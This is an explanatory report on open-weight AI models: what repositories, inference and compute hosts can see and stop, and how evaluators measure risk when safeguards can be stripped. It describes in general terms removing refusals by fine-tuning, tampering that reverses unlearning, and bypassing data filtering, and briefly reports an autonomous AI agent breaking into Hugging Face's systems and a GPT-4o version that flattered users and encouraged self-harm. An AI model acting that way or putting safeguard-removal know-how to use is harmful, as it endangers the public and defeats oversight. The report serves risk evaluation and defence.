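# Open-weight AI models: how to evaluate their risks, and how the companies that host them can detect and deter misuse

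## What open-weight models are, and what their hosts can see

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service. The difference matters for safety because people can change an open-weight model before running it, so even a developer who tests it thoroughly before publishing it can't know what they will run. After publication, the model's hosts, rather than its developer, are best placed to notice misuse, if anyone is. Hosts are companies that store open-weight models for download, run them for customers, or rent out the hardware on which customers run them.

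### Weights, refusals and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training, in which computers work through enormous amounts of text and adjust the numbers until the model predicts the text well. Inference is the use of the finished model, when a computer runs a user's prompt through the weights and returns an answer. *What's an inference provider?* (Raphaelson, 2026) describes training as the glamorous part of the business and inference as the plumbing. A fast-growing class of companies now sells inference.

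Developers usually train a model further so that it declines certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. These refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can remove the refusals. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on a small set of new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, while someone else might fine-tune it on answers to dangerous questions until it stops refusing. Both results are derivatives, meaning models made by modifying another model's weights. A derivative that has lost most of its refusals is called an uncensored model.

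Researchers have tried to train models that resist such changes, with little success so far. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid the protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it to a harmless task, and that standard tests often miss the change.

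Many open-weight releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so an outsider can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. People often call these models open-source, which is not quite right, because open-source software comes with what others need to inspect and rebuild it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, treats the research models OLMo and Pythia as more open than Meta's Llama 3 because they came with more components and fewer restrictions. For questions of risk, however, the weights are what matter. Licence terms do little to change that. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

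### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show how closed and open-weight models differ. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million monthly downloads at the time of writing. If someone had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but everyone with the old file could have kept it and passed it on.

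The developer also loses any safeguard that runs outside the model. A closed model normally runs behind filters, which are separate programs that read prompts and outputs and block the harmful ones. These filters work because they run on the developer's machines, where users cannot reach them. A developer can publish a filter with open weights, as Meta has done with Llama Guard. Responsible companies do use such tools, but a person who wants to avoid the filter can leave it off.

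Developers also can't monitor how people use downloaded copies of their models. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, look through their use for signs of abuse, and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model learns little about the harms or benefits of downloaded copies, which makes it hard to weigh one against the other. Most of what is known about misuse comes from outside observers. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

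Closed models can also be misused. Users bypass their safeguards, and some developers let customers fine-tune the models through a service. But when the developer of a closed model discovers misuse, it can act on it for every user at once.

### One model, from its developer to a private machine

Storing weights and running them are separate jobs. A model repository, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, stores weights for download. An inference provider runs the model on its own machines and answers customers' requests. A compute provider rents out machines on which customers run models themselves. Some companies have more than one of these roles and may need different rules for each.

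For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model as of early December 2026, on its own paid service on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's promise to release the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days it was in practice a closed model, because every prompt went to Moonshot's machines and Moonshot could have blocked a customer or altered the model overnight.

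On 4 November the weights became public. From then on, a repository could distribute them and observe the downloads. Hugging Face, which hosts over two million models according to its *Hub documentation*, counts downloads on its own servers from requests for certain files. Its *Models Download Stats* says that the user's computer sends no extra information. The daily figures do not show how many different people downloaded a model. For datasets, *Datasets Download Stats* describes a slightly finer method, which groups files sent to the same internet address within five minutes. Organisations on an expensive subscription can also export a log of individual download requests for their own models, with identities removed, according to the *Hub documentation*.

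A repository cannot tell what anyone does with a downloaded model. One download by an inference provider may lead to millions of requests, while another file may never be opened. The repository can decline to store a model, remove it, or restrict access to it. Meta's *Hugging Face* download instructions, for example, describe a process in which users enter personal details, accept the licence and wait for approval, which sometimes takes a few days. Removing a model stops new downloads from that repository but does not affect existing copies. Repositories also don't remove every model they could. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July whose tags advertised missing safeguards.

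An inference provider sees far more. Its machines ordinarily need the prompt in readable form to answer it, so the provider handles prompts and outputs along with account details, payment data and the timing of each request. Partnership on AI notes that such hosts may be able to monitor use much as application developers do. A provider does not necessarily keep this data, however. DeepInfra states that it generally logs only technical details, such as the cost of a request and its identification number, and reserves the right to look at a small portion of requests for debugging or security. A provider can refuse a single request, add a filter, suspend an account or stop offering the model.

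If the customer instead rents a server and copies the weights onto it, the compute provider knows who pays, which chips the customer uses and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. The customer sends prompts to their own program, and the provider does not normally read them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether unusual patterns of computing could reveal misuse. A customer who has a model search for software flaws might use an unusually large amount of computing power, but it is uncertain whether that would stand out from the other activity in a large data centre. The provider can end the rental, but that stops everything the customer is doing, harmful or not.

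Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers could keep records and enforce rules on a regulator's behalf, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that their argument about training also applies to inference. But monitoring individual prompts intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring training runs does, and people who use open-weight models are not confined to a few large clouds.

The last option is to run the model on a private machine, where there is no host and only the owner can see how it is used. This is difficult with Kimi K3.1 Pro because of the memory it needs. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the predecessor it builds on has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. Many smaller models run on inexpensive hardware. Hosts therefore have the most leverage over the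 largest models, at least until a smaller model becomes as capable.

| Where the model is | What the company can observe | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Accounts, payments, prompts, outputs | Single requests, accounts, the model itself |
| Model repository | Downloads, internet addresses; user details if there is a gate | New downloads from that repository |
| Inference provider | Accounts, payments, prompts, outputs | Single requests, accounts, its own offer of the model |
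| Compute provider | Customer identity, payments, hardware use, volume of traffic | The rental as a whole |
| Private machine | Nothing | Nothing |

### Cases that fall in between

Many requests reach an inference provider through a router, a company that forwards each request to the provider that suits it best. Since 16 November 2026, Hugging Face has sent its users' language-model requests through the router OpenRouter, which chooses among more than 80 providers, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026). A single prompt may therefore pass through Hugging Face, OpenRouter and an inference provider. Hugging Face states on its *Security & Compliance* page for routed requests that it stores neither the request nor the response, that it keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days, and that each provider's own policy covers the rest.

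A router can drop a provider but can't observe what happens inside it. In November, security researchers reported that they had planted fake secrets in prompts as a test, and that someone had tried to use them. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company dropped three providers after its own investigation and withdrew the label "zero data retention" (a promise not to store prompts and outputs) from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It also began checking whether providers forward requests to third parties, which suggests that it couldn't reliably tell before. OpenRouter is a sizable part of the market. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, puts its traffic at roughly 25 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day.

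In a dedicated deployment, the host sets up and maintains a machine for one customer. Hugging Face, which also sells this service, promises on the service's *Security & Compliance* page that it does not store the content of requests, although it keeps logs for 30 days. For oversight, such a deployment resembles a rented server, but more because the host chooses this than because the technology requires it.

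Customers may also upload their own derivative of a model for the host to run. The file name may reveal little about the model, but the host has the weights, and Casper and colleagues describe methods that can reconstruct from weights alone which model descends from which. The host can't determine from ancestry whether the derivative still refuses any requests, so it would have to send the derivative test prompts to find out.

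Private inference hides customers' prompts from the inference provider. In the arrangement Miller describes, the prompt travels encrypted to protected hardware, and only the code running inside can read it. The hardware issues a certificate identifying that code, which customers can check before they send anything. Any filter would have to be part of the code. Without one, the provider would see roughly what a compute provider sees.

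### How far open-weight models lag behind

How much this matters depends on what the models can do. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

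These figures grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. When Kimi's weights came out, the lag was 64 days. The lag at release may be more useful for planning, because it measures how long a capability was available only through a service before people could download it. It has varied without an obvious trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 95 for Kimi K3.

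Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One likely reason for the difference is that developers, deliberately or not, train towards the public tests. Three months is therefore probably at the low end for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The three-month figure also leaves out unreleased closed models, and it measures general ability, so the lag in a particular skill such as hacking can be quite different.

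### What openness is good for

The most obvious benefit is to researchers, who can use the weights to study a model's inner workings and can later repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, since no company can withdraw or silently update it. Casper and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with the risks, credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Developers of closed models also benefit, since they often adopt techniques that others worked out on open ones.

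Openness also tends to lower prices. Any provider may offer the same weights, so customers can switch if one becomes slow or expensive. For routine work such as summarising documents, they may pay a fraction of what the best closed models cost. Even on Moonshot's own service, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 at launch. It is hard to estimate how much this adds to the wider economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and had to infer from research on open-source software and open science.

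An incident in July 2026 illustrates how open-weight models can serve both privacy and defence. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and the company wanted to use AI models to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the commercial services it tried first blocked the work, because the log was full of real attack commands and their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The analysis sent no attacker data or stolen credentials outside the company. This is one case, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but any security team could meet the same difficulty. The company added that it was not arguing against safeguards on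 hosted models.

An attacker running the same model on a private machine would have the same speed and privacy. Evaluators therefore have to decide what to test, since the version they have is only one of many that people may end up running. Hosts have to work out what they can do about misuse where they can still see some of the activity.

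## What to test when anyone can change the model

An evaluator can test an open-weight model in three forms: the service a company runs, with its filters, account rules and settings; the released weights, which the evaluator can run without filters; and any modified version someone could make from those weights. Most published tests cover the service or the released weights, although the people most determined to do harm have good reason to use a modified version.

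A model can get different results on its developer's service than when another company runs the released weights. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, tested Kimi K3 once on Moonshot's own service, with a filter active, and once on another company's machines, which ran the official weights without a filter. The results differed so much that the auditor advised against basing policy on any single score. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the filter, because the model also reasoned step by step in only one of the set-ups.

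Which form of a model to test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A hospital choosing an inference provider needs to know how the service behaves. A government worried about biological weapons should test modified models, but also the service, because many people who might misuse a model lack the hardware or patience to run one themselves.

Developers have mostly tested their models as released, without modifying them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of earlier releases estimated harm from how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which measures only the released version. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) looked at what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published and found no sign that any of them had tested a model with its safeguards removed. In March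 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

When a model's weights are public, the worst case is the highest score on a dangerous task that an adversary with a given budget could achieve by modifying the model. An evaluator has time to try only some of the modifications available to that adversary, so the evaluator's best score is only a lower bound on the worst case. If that score is 40%, the worst case is at least 40%, leaving random variation aside, but the test can't show whether it is 41% or 90%.

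Even without modifying the model, an evaluator can't try every prompt that might make it comply. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Ordinary testing therefore gives a lower bound on what the released weights can do, and a weaker lower bound on what modified versions can do.

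An upper bound would require evidence that no modification in A could push the model past it. Nobody can try every modification, and no theory yet predicts from a model's weights how capable it could become with further training. A also grows after release, even though the weights stay the same, because training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Without a budget limit, the bound would be meaningless, because an adversary with enough money could ignore the released model and train a new one.

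Evaluators can state what kind of adversary they have in mind and then try harder than that adversary would. Che and colleagues compare this to structural engineering, where designers make a building withstand several times the load they expect it to carry. The comparison is a little generous to AI evaluation. Engineers have good theories of how steel fails, whereas AI evaluators can't be sure that even a large safety margin is large enough, though it is much better than none.

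### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. To measure it, Dombrowski and colleagues estimate "effective dangerous capability," which is the model's accuracy on a dangerous subject multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with.

A hypothetical model answers 60% of questions on a dangerous subject correctly but complies with only 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective capability is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3%. Removing its safeguards adds no knowledge and slightly damages the model, possibly erasing a little of what it knew, so accuracy falls to 58%. Compliance, however, rises to 95%. Effective capability is now 0.58 × 0.95 = 0.551, or about 55%, and the safety gap is about 52 percentage points.

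The multiplication assumes that the model would be as accurate on dangerous requests as it is on the test questions. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred to measure accuracy and compliance together, using realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous. To measure accuracy, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to dangerous tasks. The researchers counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so refusals could not lower the accuracy score. To measure compliance, they used an AI model to generate 1,111 openly dangerous requests and a separate AI system to judge whether each response complied.

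They ran these tests on five Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and five Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion), before and after removing the safeguards. In biology, accuracy rose with size, from around 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But the modified models complied with as many as 95% of requests, while the originals typically complied with fewer than 5%.

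The safety gap therefore grew with size, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. Yet the effective capability of most of the original models stayed below 5% at every size, except for Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more readily to begin with. To someone who tested only the released weights, a 405-billion-parameter model would look about as safe as a 1-billion-parameter model.

Removing the safeguards sometimes made the models worse at other things. Dombrowski and colleagues used two existing removal methods. One lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, and the other had little effect. An evaluator who used only the more damaging method could easily underestimate what a modified model can do.

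The study covers two families of models from 2024, whose safeguards were fairly simple. The largest model was too big for the toolkit, so the researchers modified a compressed copy and could use only one of the two methods. Their estimate may also be too high if models do worse on real dangerous tasks than on multiple-choice questions. These limits cast little doubt on the rise in compliance, which is far too large to be an artefact of the test.

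The gap between effective capability before and after safeguard removal is also easy to misread on its own. It is almost zero both for a model that lacks knowledge of a subject and for one that has the knowledge but never had safeguards. An evaluation should report both capability figures, along with the accuracy and compliance used to calculate each.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals shows what it already knows, but an adversary could also train it to be better at something dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI took both steps itself to test how harmful the model could become. Wallace and colleagues, who describe the work, call this malicious fine-tuning. It is a worst-case evaluation, which tests what a capable adversary could get from the weights by modifying them.

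They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. Few criminals have such resources, so the assumption is cautious for most threats.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

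The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down, errors in written protocols, experiments that had gone wrong, and long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. On the long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the modified version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The modified version did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had prepared training data for that task.

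Wallace and colleagues also tested three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. At the time, o3 was one of OpenAI's best closed models. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. It generally scored higher than the other open-weight models, but often only slightly. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well on these as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

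The training did very little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. The researchers tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string, and on five simulated networks that require a longer chain of steps. The modified model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 outscored both. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

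Wallace and colleagues give a plausible explanation. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Extra training on hacking did not fix these weaknesses. The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

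OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI then released the model.

OpenAI was in some ways the best-placed organisation to test its own release, since it knew the model and had training methods that few outsiders could match. But it also had a conflict of interest, because it wanted to release the model and it chose the tests, the amount of effort and when to stop. Outsiders can't check the modified versions, because OpenAI did not release them and described its methods only in general terms. That was sensible, since a full account would have helped the adversaries it had in mind. SecureBio's involvement gives some outside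 support for the biology results, but not for the hacking results.

The study also has technical limits, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, so a real adversary might do better. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model basic tools, and other researchers have got better results with more elaborate ones. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous material out of the model's original training data, and the team did not try putting it back.

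Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what an adversary could make from those rivals. This makes gpt-oss look further ahead than it was, and so errs on the cautious side by overstating its marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. It does not affect how dangerous the modified gpt-oss is in absolute terms. They also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, none of which looks important by itself.

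The method remains more useful than the findings. The team left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because no model was then close to a worrying level. It also attributed most of the hacking failures to weaknesses that newer models have largely overcome. A developer releasing a frontier open-weight model in late 2026 would have to test for self-improvement and retest hacking ability.

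### Tampering as a method of evaluation

Few evaluators have a budget like OpenAI's. Che and colleagues studied whether much cheaper modifications could still improve an evaluation. They call these tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal calculations rather than its prompts.

They started with one model, Llama 3 8B, and eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a particular subject. The subject was again biology related to weapons, and they measured the model's knowledge of it with the biology questions from the same proxy test. They then tested 65 versions of the model against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table shows scores for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods. Guessing would result in a score of 25%.

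| Model | Correct answers, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

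An evaluator who used only prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had worked almost perfectly. But after tampering that took at most 16 steps of further training, the same model scored 66%, close to the original's 70%, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. The one method that largely held up, tamper attack resistance, had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to produce fluent text, and a developer would be unlikely to release it.

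Tampering can also help evaluate models that nobody outside the company can modify. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from the researchers defending the models, and fine-tuning matched or beat those in 60 of the 65 versions. A developer of a closed model could therefore use tampering to get a cautious estimate of what stronger prompt attacks might achieve in the future.

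The attacks also overlapped a good deal. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well they worked, which suggests that a small, varied selection could reveal most of what a long list would. However, this finding comes from versions of a single model that is small by current standards, and Casper and colleagues say that there is no general understanding yet of which attacks an evaluator needs. Results also depend heavily on an attack's settings, so a half-hearted attempt can make a weak safeguard look strong, and developers who want a good result have little incentive to try harder.

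Standard tools would make such results easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) combines attacks and defences, and measures harmful compliance and general ability after each attack. It also includes harmless fine-tuning, since ordinary customers can weaken a safeguard without meaning to. But Casper and colleagues find that no framework yet covers everything an adversary could do. Most research concerns fine-tuning, although compressing a model or merging it with another can also make it less safe.

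### Testing whether a safeguard lasts

A sufficiently determined adversary can undo any safeguard, so the useful measurement is how much time, money, data and skill that takes. The evaluator compares the protected model with a similar one that never had the safeguard. They put more and more effort into removing the safeguard and record how quickly the protected model's score approaches that of the unprotected one. They also have to test general ability, because a broken model would otherwise pass.

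Test results also depend on who attacks the defence. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of defences often report that their defences withstand thousands of hostile training examples or more. Other researchers usually break the same defences within several hundred training steps.

The most promising results so far come from filtering the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on all the data and others on data from which they had removed documents that seemed related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of all documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. The filtered models scored close to chance on one form of the biology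 test and showed no noticeable loss of ability in other subjects. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of text. Scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. By this measure, the protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training. Harmless fine-tuning didn't weaken this protection, but it quickly weakened the protection from circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing when a forbidden subject comes up.

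How much of an obstacle 10,000 steps is depends on which resources an adversary lacks. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, and Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training data may be harder to get. The proxy test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of getting this data hinders adversaries.

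A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model doesn't need to have learned a fact if it can look it up. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood the passage and fine-tuning together. A durability test that leaves out search tools and reference documents will therefore make filtering look better than it is.

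Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise technical facts come from a small number of documents, which can be removed, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere.

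OpenAI had less encouraging results when it roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in the training of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology. One possible reason is that the original amount was so large that half of it was still plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering may matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish enough of them for anyone to check.

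Some of the researchers have become more cautious. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, a University of Oxford (2025) announcement quoted Stephen Casper, one of its two lead authors, as saying that the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities even after further training. The other lead author, Kyle O'Brien, has since written that the paper may have been too optimistic. In an autumn 2026 post, O'Brien (2026) argues that filtering alone is insufficient because attackers can train the missing knowledge back in or supply it in the prompt.

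O'Brien's reason for the change is that models have become much more useful. In 2025 the team assumed that someone who could already find dangerous documents would gain little from a model that could read them. O'Brien can program without AI agents, but now has them running experiments around the clock and finds them enormously helpful. An attacker who has the right documents could benefit in the same way. A reader replying to an earlier post by O'Brien raised a related worry, that a clever enough model might work out the missing knowledge from general science. Tests on models of 6.9 billion parameters can't settle that question, which becomes more important as open-weight models improve.

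### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing hacking data

Moonshot deliberately limited a dangerous skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, and published a figure for the effect, which developers rarely do. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, the company removed cybersecurity-related data from the training material and from the simulated environments in which the model practised. It wanted to limit the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws while preserving its general programming skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

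The reduction is real but modest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's predecessor scored 33%. Without the measures, the score would have risen by 57.5 points instead of 48, so the filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase. It also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can often check whether an exploit works and try again if it doesn't. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since the model will fail some tasks every time, but retrying would probably make up for part of the difference.

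The two scores also don't show how the released model would perform after an adversary trained it on the missing material, because both come from versions that Moonshot made itself. There is reason to expect the model to resist such training less than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did. Maier says K3.1 Pro was built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the changes made in the later stages of training. If that is right, the model has probably kept whatever the base had learned about hacking, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* had never seen most of the dangerous material.

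Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology. A programmer who can find and fix a security flaw knows much of what an attacker needs, and Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skills as an unsolved problem. O'Brien finds Moonshot's results weak and worries that headlines about curbed hacking ability will make readers think the problem is under control.

Outsiders who have the weights and enough hardware can test the model's durability by training it further and measuring how far its hacking ability rises, and at what cost. They would have to use other tests, because Moonshot's is private, and they don't have the unfiltered version for comparison. Moonshot has both its test and the unfiltered version, so it could run the experiment more easily than anyone else and publish the score after tampering next to the 81%.

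## Comparing open and closed models on the same tests

Moonshot's 81% is hard to compare with another developer's figure because each company picks its own tasks and conditions. A cross-cutting evaluation applies the same risk tests to open and closed models from many developers, so that differences in scores come from the models rather than the testing. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publish some of the most detailed comparisons of this kind. Much of what they published about open-weight models in 2026 concerns hacking.

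### What a fair comparison holds equal

Every model should get the same tasks, and the tasks have to be hard enough to separate the models. On a general-knowledge test that CAISI used when it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.5% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.7% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The best closed models can also become too capable for a test to measure. When Anthropic gave selected security organisations access to a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it knew of no public test hard enough to measure how well the model built exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

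Some of the tasks should be secret, since developers may train their models on public ones. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 12 points below Claude Opus 4.8 on a public programming test and 19 points below it on a private one. Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, had placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. The two tests measure different programming skills, so training on public questions may explain only part of the difference between the two gaps.

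The models also need the same tools. A model attacks a network through an agent program, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. A better agent program can raise any model's score. But identical settings are not always fair. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends. It makes more sense to put the same effort into finding good settings for each model.

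Budgets are harder to equalise, because an evaluator can count tokens, hours or money. The time limit, for example, can change how far apart two models appear. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai's own tests compared its next model, GLM-5.3, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on developing attacks. After two hours, GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks and Mythos 5 had finished 181. After six hours, the totals were 130 and 247. The gap grew from 76 tasks to 117, so a shorter test would have understated Mythos 5's lead.

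Comparing models at equal cost instead of equal numbers of tokens tends to favour open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one attempt at a long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, with each attempt using 100 million tokens. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds and the failures do not expose the attacker. An evaluation should compare models at equal numbers of tokens and also publish the cost of each success.

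Finally, evaluators should report capability and safeguards separately. If a closed model solves 10% of hacking tasks because a filter blocks the rest, and an open-weight model solves 30%, the closed model may still be better at hacking. CAISI therefore tested the closed models' capability with their outer filters switched off, and tested their safeguards in the form the public gets. It left every model's trained refusals in place. This made little difference in exploit development, where GLM-5.2 never refused, but in biology it could easily have hidden a model's capability. Testing every model with equal effort is also not a worst-case evaluation, because an adversary can retrain the open-weight model.

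### Turning scores into months

Raschka counts the capability lag from the day a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Some evaluators instead draw a trend line through the scores of the best closed models and use the date when the line reaches the open-weight model's score. The line smooths out long gaps between releases and sudden jumps in scores, but it can give a date when no closed model had reached that score.

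Either method needs a single score, and models have often taken different tests. CAISI combines them with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

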